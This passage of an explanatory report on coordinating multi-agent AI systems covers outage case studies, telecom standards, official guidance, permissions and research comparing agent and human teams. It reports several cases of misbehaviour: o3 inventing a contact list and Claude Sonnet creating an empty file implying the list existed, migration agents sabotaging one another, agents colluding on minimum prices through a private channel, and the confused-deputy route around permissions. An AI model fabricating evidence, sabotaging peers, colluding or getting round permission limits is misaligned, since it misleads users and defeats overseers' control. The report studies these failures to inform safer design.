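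AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the conflict before turning them on again. Its report is strong evidence about the mechanism, because the company could reconstruct the events in detail and was describing its own mistake. It provides little evidence of how often such conflicts happen. The Pragmatic Engineer adds that AWS didn't explain in the report why the repair took so long. Howard said in his talk that one reason was the records' long machine-generated names, which tired engineers found hard to tell apart.

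### Priorities and turns in telephone networks

Telephone companies have dealt with competing control programs for years. Janz and colleagues report that standards for coordinating them date back to Release 10 of the specifications from 3GPP, the main mobile standards body. The same problem has come up again in O-RAN, a design for open radio networks whose controllers can host many separate control programs.

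The European standards body ETSI uses the term "closed loop" for a program that repeatedly observes, decides and acts. Its standards offer three ways to keep closed loops from interfering with each other. If one loop lowers a radio cell's power to save energy while another raises it to improve coverage, the operator can give one loop a higher priority, turn off one loop's ability to change the power, or make them take turns. Turning off the ability works like an enforced task assignment, while priorities and turns set an order of action.

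Janz and colleagues consider these methods dependable and easy to understand, but unsuited to large numbers of agents with conflicting preferences. They recommend using permissions and priorities to rule out unacceptable actions, then a decision method to choose among the rest, and testing the choice on a simulated network before carrying it out. If something still goes wrong, the system should restore the network's last working settings and alert an operator. Amazon's automation couldn't restore working settings by itself.

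The draft also suggests putting closely connected tasks under one central controller and giving other agents a simple way to interact with it. This resembles assigning two entangled software features to one agent. Part of the draft's support comes from a mathematical study by Lovén, who also co-wrote the draft. The draft notes that the study is a preprint still under review.

Standards describe what a network should be able to do, so they aren't evidence of how many conflicts operators avoid. The gains Li and colleagues measured in O-RAN aren't evidence of this either, because they didn't come from assigning priorities or turns.

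### A mailing list that did not exist

Live agents can fail in ways other than overwriting and deadlock. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. Four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list of 93 people, instead of reporting that there was no list.

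The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real, and each agent lost more than eight hours. The organisers eventually banned o3 from the Village after months of similar fabrications.

Taking turns wouldn't have helped, because each agent had already seen the earlier agents' work and treated it as correct. Making one agent responsible for the contact list might have helped if the others had to ask that agent where the list came from. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence. But this was one incident, and they don't report testing the remedy.

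### What official guidance recommends

Five researchers at the Gradient Institute wrote the Australian report, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published in August 2026. It offers a range of possible controls without prescribing any, and a disclaimer says that it doesn't commit the government to a course of action. For an organisation that runs all its own agents, the suggestions include:

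| Subject | Suggested controls |
|---|---|
| Roles | State each agent's role for every stage of a task, and name the people accountable for the system |
| Handing over work | Use forms with fixed fields, so that missing information is obvious |
| Permissions | Give an agent that receives a task only the rights it needs, and check them again before each sensitive action |
| Identity | Give every running agent its own lasting identity, linked to a named owner, and avoid shared accounts |
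| Shutting down | When a lead stops, stop the agents it started, and set time limits in case some keep running |

Stating roles at every stage is meant to keep agents from drifting off their task during long exchanges, not to reserve files. Reid and colleagues illustrate handovers with a chatbot that asks a booking agent for a flight but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent guesses wrongly when the request is in ordinary prose, but stops and asks when the request is a form with the airport field empty.

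Without separate identities, copies of one model can be impossible to tell apart in the records. If ten agents use the same account, a log can show that the account deleted a file but not which agent did it. Separate identities help people find the cause and let the system give each agent different rights, though an identity alone doesn't prevent the deletion.

On handovers, Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which about a third of failures came from miscoordination between agents. They also cite work by Barrak on a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, where a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure and later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors. For permissions and identity, they rely on established security practice and expert guidance, not on trials comparing teams with and without the controls. Ten people from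 industry also advised them on current practice.

### Permissions and prompts

The guidance's most useful distinction is between limits that software enforces and instructions that work only if the agent follows them. Reid and colleagues warn of what security specialists call the confused deputy problem, in which an agent without permission to do something asks another agent that has it, and the second agent complies because it assumes the request is legitimate. Telling an agent in its prompt that it is only a reviewer won't reliably prevent this, and neither will removing its editing tools if another agent will make the edit for it.

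Claude Code has some protection against this. According to Anthropic, it labels messages from other agents so that the recipient can distinguish them from the user's. An agent can't approve a permission request on the user's behalf or get around a refusal by passing the action to a teammate. But agents normally start with their lead's permission mode, and users can't choose a different mode for each one at the start. If the lead runs with permission checks off, so do all the others. This falls short of the recommendation to narrow an agent's rights each time work is handed on, although a role with a restricted list of tools can partly make up for it.

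An approval step may not involve any judgement. A Claude Code agent can send the lead a plan before it edits anything, but the software approves the plan without the lead reviewing it. The agent's later actions still go through the usual permission checks. However, nobody has compared its plan with its teammates' plans, so two approved plans could change the same file.

Permissions also can't replace an order of action. Amazon's slow Enactor had permission to update the regional name and held the right lock while doing so. Removing its access would have prevented the outage, but also its useful updates. The system needed to let it write but reject that plan, because a newer one was already in place.

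## How machine agents differ from human teams

Many of these controls copy the way offices run, so it matters how well research on people applies to agents. In 1967 the sociologist James Thompson described three ways the parts of an organisation can depend on each other and matched each with a method of coordination. The last column of the table below adds cases from the experiments on agents.

| Dependence | Meaning | How to coordinate it | Case among agents |
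|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Each part adds to the whole without using the others' output | Common rules | Searching separate code for security flaws |
| Sequential | One part needs what another has finished | A plan or timetable | Functions that build on earlier functions |
| Reciprocal | Each part needs the other's output | Continual adjustment to each other | Two new settings for one function |

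Dividing tasks suits pooled work and an order of action suits sequential work, but neither is enough for reciprocal work. Thompson expected organisations to place people with reciprocal work in the same small unit, because adjusting to each other takes more effort than other kinds of coordination. In CooperBench, a single agent, the smallest possible unit, often did better than two on the entangled features.

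*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as managing the dependencies between activities. Malone and Crowston hoped this definition would let fields such as economics and computer science use each other's solutions. When three workers in a workshop need the same machine, they can queue, keep to booked times, bid for it or let a manager decide. Malone and Crowston treat task assignment the same way, because a worker's time is also a limited resource. For activities that must happen in order, they list notification and tracking alongside sequencing, since an order works only if somebody learns that the earlier step is done. Claude Code's agents sometimes skip this notification by failing to mark a finished task as complete.

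Malone and Crowston thought incentives would matter much more among people than among programs, because a programmer controls what a program tries to do. Language-model agents fall somewhere between the two. Their operators set their goals, but the three agents migrating one backend still sabotaged each other in pursuit of those goals.

### Why larger teams lose output

The psychologist Ivan Steiner expressed the cost of working together as a formula in 1972:

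actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses

Some of a team's losses come from poor coordination, when members get in each other's way, and others come from weak motivation, when members leave the effort to somebody else. Agents clearly have coordination losses. They may also have something like motivation losses, since many of the agents that served different users did nothing in larger teams, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same as in people.

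Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system, warned in 1975 that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Newcomers need training from people who are already busy, and somebody has to divide the work again. The number of pairs who may need to talk also grows quickly. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five people and 3,160 for eighty. If one of the eighty acts as coordinator and the others deal only with that person, there are 79 links, but the coordinator has to handle all of them.

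Communication adds overhead for teams of agents too. In the self-assigning teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues tested, the number of messages rose with team size (r = 0.48), as did token use, while speed hardly changed.

Khatua and colleagues say that extra members typically make human teams more productive, whereas pairs of agents in CooperBench did worse than one agent. They don't report how people did on the same tasks, so CooperBench can't show that pairs of programmers would have done better. Brooks also described a common situation in which extra members do harm.

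### Unclear roles and how people repair them

Workplace research uses "role" more broadly than to mean a title or a list of reserved files. *Personality traits, role ambiguity, and relational competence*, an article about teachers, defines a role as a set of expectations about how someone in a position should behave. Role ambiguity means that the person finds those expectations unclear.

Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues (2008), in *A Meta-Analysis of Work Demand Stressors and Job Performance*, combined 114 samples, covering 22,258 employees, to measure how role ambiguity relates to performance:

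| Measure of performance | Correlation with role ambiguity |
|---|---|
| Employees' own ratings | −0.30 |
| Supervisors' ratings | −0.19 |
| Objective measures, such as sales | −0.17 |
| All measures combined | −0.24 |

These figures are corrected for measurement error. Without the correction, the combined figure is −0.20. A correlation of −0.24 means that differences in role ambiguity account for about 6% of the differences in performance. This link is modest, and it varied a good deal between samples. It was strongest where employees rated themselves, possibly because unhappy employees answer questions about both role ambiguity and performance more negatively.

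The figures also cover individual employees and don't measure team performance. They can't show that clearer roles would raise performance, since a struggling employee may get less guidance or find the same guidance harder to follow.

Contradictory demands from different people were less strongly linked to performance (−0.10) than unclear demands were. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that an employee can negotiate priorities with the people making the demands. The migration agents also faced contradictory demands, but they turned to sabotage first.

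People also have informal ways to fill gaps in a role. If a customer's complaint falls outside everyone's job description, an experienced clerk knows that such complaints usually go to whoever made the sale, knows which salesperson will reply, and can ask a colleague if in doubt. Anthropic makes a similar point about norms, reputation and recourse, and adds that language models have learned about these customs from text but may not have acquired the habit of acting on them. An agent's instructions should therefore cover what an office leaves unstated, such as whom to ask about a shared file and what to do if nobody answers.

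### When copies choose alike

Most of the agents in an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment chose the same name for a new branch of code, whereas a group of human programmers would probably have chosen many. In several runs of another task, agents that could write a story about anything titled their first submission "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another swarm to build something impressive, over half the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that could compile itself. Although these agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

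Anthropic expects agents to be less similar in ordinary use, where they come from different companies and have different histories. But agents on one organisation's team often share the same model and nearly the same prompt. Software can easily keep their branch names distinct by adding each agent's number to the name. Similarity is harder to fix in a reviewer, because a copy of the agent that made a mistake may well overlook it. A different model might be a better reviewer.

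Choosing alike helps agents when they need to match. According to *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of one model tend to do well in games that reward the same choice and badly in games that require different ones. Knowing that the partner is a copy doesn't help when the choices must differ.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on the first kind of problem. For example, two players each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if the numbers match. Random choices would match once in a hundred tries, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100 because those numbers stand out.

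The human results came from an earlier study of about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions for each city. The score was the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If six of ten players choose A, three choose B and one chooses C, there are 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 36 matching ordered pairs out of 10 × 9 = 90, so the score is 0.4.

Models matched each other more often than people did when the instruction was simply to pick an answer. Their lead shrank when the instruction was to coordinate, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. Many of those questions depended on culture, but the models tended to choose options in the middle. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant answer raised their performance to the human level or above. More reasoning didn't help. One model often reasoned at length and then took the first option, which didn't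 help it coordinate because the researchers had shuffled the options.

A team that mixes people and agents, or several models, shouldn't rely on an unstated convention when it can write the rule down in one sentence. A person may think it obvious that the oldest request goes first, while an agent takes the one at the top of its list.

### The same guessing game for people and models

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) directly compares LLMs with humans on a task that rewards different behaviour. Each player in a group secretly submits a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target within 15 rounds. Players can't communicate, but after each round they all learn either whether the total was too high or too low, or exactly how far off it was.

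Suppose two players must submit numbers that add up to 70, and both start with 25. The total is 20 too low. If both add 20, it becomes 20 too high, and if both then subtract 20, they are back at 25 each. They can reach the target if each corrects half the error, or if one keeps the same number while the other corrects all of it. When the total is off by 1, only the second way works, because players can submit only whole numbers.

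The human results date from 2011, and the models played with the same targets and group sizes. The table shows the share of games solved when players learned the exact error and the models had instructions to reason step by step.

| Group size | People | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 98% | 98% | 100% | 77% | 48% |
| 4–7 | 64% | 80% | 72% | 12% | 4% |
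| 10–17 | 50% | 30% | 45% | 0% | 5% |

Human and AI groups both did worse as they grew. The DeepSeek models kept up with people in small and medium groups, so the results don't show a general human advantage. In groups of those sizes, DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer rounds than people when players learned only the direction of the error. Each experimental condition had only 20 to 44 games, and all the models are now old.

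Human and model groups behaved differently even where their scores were close. Some people, but no models, kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate. With exact feedback, 4% of people did this in small groups, 12% in medium groups and 19% in large groups. Without step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed in 13 of 44 small-group games. It finished the failed games only 1.2 away from the target on average, as one would expect if every player kept reacting to an error that only one should fix.

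Maini and colleagues then advised the models to develop a consistent role that differed from the others'. This didn't reliably help, and most models took longer. Mixing different models in one group didn't help either, because it made the agents' guesses more varied without giving any agent a reason to stop changing its guess.

The advice left each agent to work out its own role. A task assignment would be more definite, and a good one is easy to find for two players. If B always submits 50 and A may submit anything from 0 to 50, A can reach every target in the game (51 to 100), and with exact feedback A needs at most two rounds. Maini and colleagues didn't test such a rule, but it shows how much assigning roles can help when the roles determine who may react.

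Researchers also trained a small model to change its number less often. Groups generally did best with versions that changed their numbers at an intermediate rate, since a group can't correct an error if no agent changes its number. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes the same swings in groups of ten agents trying to hit a target number. Agents running one reasoning model, Qwen3, got stuck thinking about what the others might do.

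### Facts that only one member knows

Groups of people and groups of agents both do poorly when each member holds a different piece of the answer. Psychologists study this weakness with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows point to a wrong choice, but the facts that only single members know, taken together, point to the right one. Members don't know which of their facts the others lack.

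In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave such tasks to groups of people and groups of GPT-4.1 agents. In one task, four members choose where to take people in an emergency. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the footpaths to North Hill. One member also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out both towns, which leaves North Hill, reached by road.

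| Share of correct answers | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

In Steiner's terms, the last column is the potential, and the gap between it and the middle column is the process loss. People lost 22 percentage points and the agents lost 50. This comparison covers only three tasks, but the human failing is well established. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups discuss shared facts much more than facts known to only one member.

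On a larger set of 65 tasks, groups running 15 different models averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Newer models have only partly closed the gap. In Anthropic's version, groups of four chose between two options, with 400 episodes per model. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and those running other models between 17% and 36%, while single agents with all the facts came close to 100%. Most of these groups did worse than chance because the shared facts favoured the wrong option.

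Larger groups gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. However, Li and colleagues had to use different tasks for different group sizes.

Carefully dividing the reading among agents creates the conditions of a hidden-profile task, because an agent that reads only its own files learns things that its teammates don't know. Each role should therefore include reporting what the agent learns as well as doing the work.

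Li and colleagues set an order for the agents' discussion. Every agent spent two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summed up the evidence and voted. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 4% to 80% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 73% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The procedure combined an order with advice on what to write, so either could have caused the gain. Making each agent disclose everything in its first message raised accuracy above 90% for both models, so the agents could use the facts once someone had mentioned them.

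Giving one of four agents the role of dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% on the tasks tested, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. A dissenter may help a group that agrees too early and hinder one that was already sharing its facts, so designers need to test the role with the model they intend to use.

### Whether a team follows its best member

A team can also fail to use its best-informed member's answer, even when that member has been identified. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four agents discussed a question for four rounds and then voted. On five academic tests the teams combined different models, and the "expert" was whichever model did best on each question. The table gives the share of 100 questions answered correctly on each test.

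| Test | Best single model | Team not told who the expert is | Team told | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Teams that had been told who their expert was fell short of the last column by 4% to 24%. Pappu and colleagues report that such teams fell short of their experts by 6% to 41%, but those percentages compare the last column with teams that had not been told. The last column is a demanding standard, because it counts every question that any member got right, including by a lucky guess.

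Teams that were told which model was the expert beat the best single model on four tests and roughly matched it on the fifth. But the researchers could identify the right expert for each question only because they had the answers. Teams without that help never beat the best single model.

The evidence of wasted expertise is stronger on three exercises that psychologists designed for people. In one, a crew stranded on the moon ranks 15 items by their value for survival. One agent received the reasons behind NASA's official ranking. Even when teams knew which agent was the expert, their error was 82% higher than the expert's alone, and 59% and 74% higher on the other two exercises. These teams used older, cheaper models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

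The transcripts suggest that the agents compromised too readily. In one, the expert explained that a portable heater didn't deserve a higher rank because the spacesuits already controlled temperature, but a teammate proposed moving it up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more made larger errors on two of the three exercises, and teams of eight did worse than teams of two. However, the agents' readiness to compromise also meant that a member told to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

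Pappu and colleagues write that human teams do reach their expert's level once the teams know who the expert is. This claim comes from earlier studies. The researchers didn't run people through their own procedure, so the contrast between humans and agents is less certain than the results for agents.

Naming an expert here worked much like giving an agent a role label, because every member kept an equal vote. A designer who knows which agent is best informed could give it the final decision and limit the others to advising. The team would then do at least as well as the expert alone, as long as the advice didn't mislead the expert.

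### Briefing and copying an agent

People often spend an hour in a meeting before weeks of work, so explaining a task takes little time compared with doing it. Anthropic argues that for an agent, passing on context takes about as much work as acting on it, though it gives no measurements. If so, handing a small job to another agent roughly doubles the work. Dividing a task is then worthwhile only when the pieces are large compared with their briefings, or when finishing early is worth the extra tokens. The average CooperBench feature was probably too small to justify handing it to a separate agent.

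A copied agent needs no training because it starts with everything the original knew, which removes one of Brooks's reasons for his law. But the copies are as alike as agents can be, so each needs its own task at the moment of copying. They also inherit any mistaken beliefs the original had.

An operator can also change an agent's role at once, while a person may need years of training to change professions. Long practice is therefore a weaker reason to keep an agent in one role. Reassigning work quickly can be useful, as when LATTE's lead took tasks back from stalled workers, but each task still needs a single owner at any one time. Experience within a job also still matters, because an agent that has just read a large module can usually fix the next bug in it with fewer tokens than one that has to read it first.

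### Reputation without memory

People learn which colleagues keep their commitments. Agents that start afresh for each job don't know this about each other unless the system keeps a record. This is partly why the broken commitments in CooperBench did harm.

Anthropic tested whether agents could learn whom to trust within one job. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent wasn't warned that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models can learn which sources are reliable during a job, but they lose that information when the job ends unless it is saved.

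A useful record might list which agent claimed to have finished each task and whether the work then passed its tests. The coordinator could give important files to agents with good records and check the other agents' work more often. Unlike a human reputation, the record should cover the model and its prompt as well as the individual agent, because if one copy of a model breaks a promise, that is evidence about every copy with the same instructions. The record would help others decide how much to rely on an agent, but it may also do little to deter bad work, because an agent that will be shut down in an hour has no future assignments to lose.

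### Acting faster than people can intervene

Some office conflicts develop slowly enough to leave to a manager. When agents flooded the job queue, each agent's program requested a place 30 times a second. In the minute a supervisor might take to notice and respond, each program would send 1,800 more requests.

Agents can also reach an agreement before anyone reviews it. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers in a pricing game and gave them a private channel. By the third round, they had agreed on minimum prices. When they had no direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings.

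People therefore have to decide ownership and priority before the work starts, and software has to enforce those decisions during the work. Asking for approval at every step would restore human control but remove most of the speed. If each step takes an agent ten minutes and each approval takes an hour, the agent waits six times as long as it works. It makes more sense to require approval only for irreversible actions, such as a payment or the deletion of a live database, and to let agents do other work while they wait.
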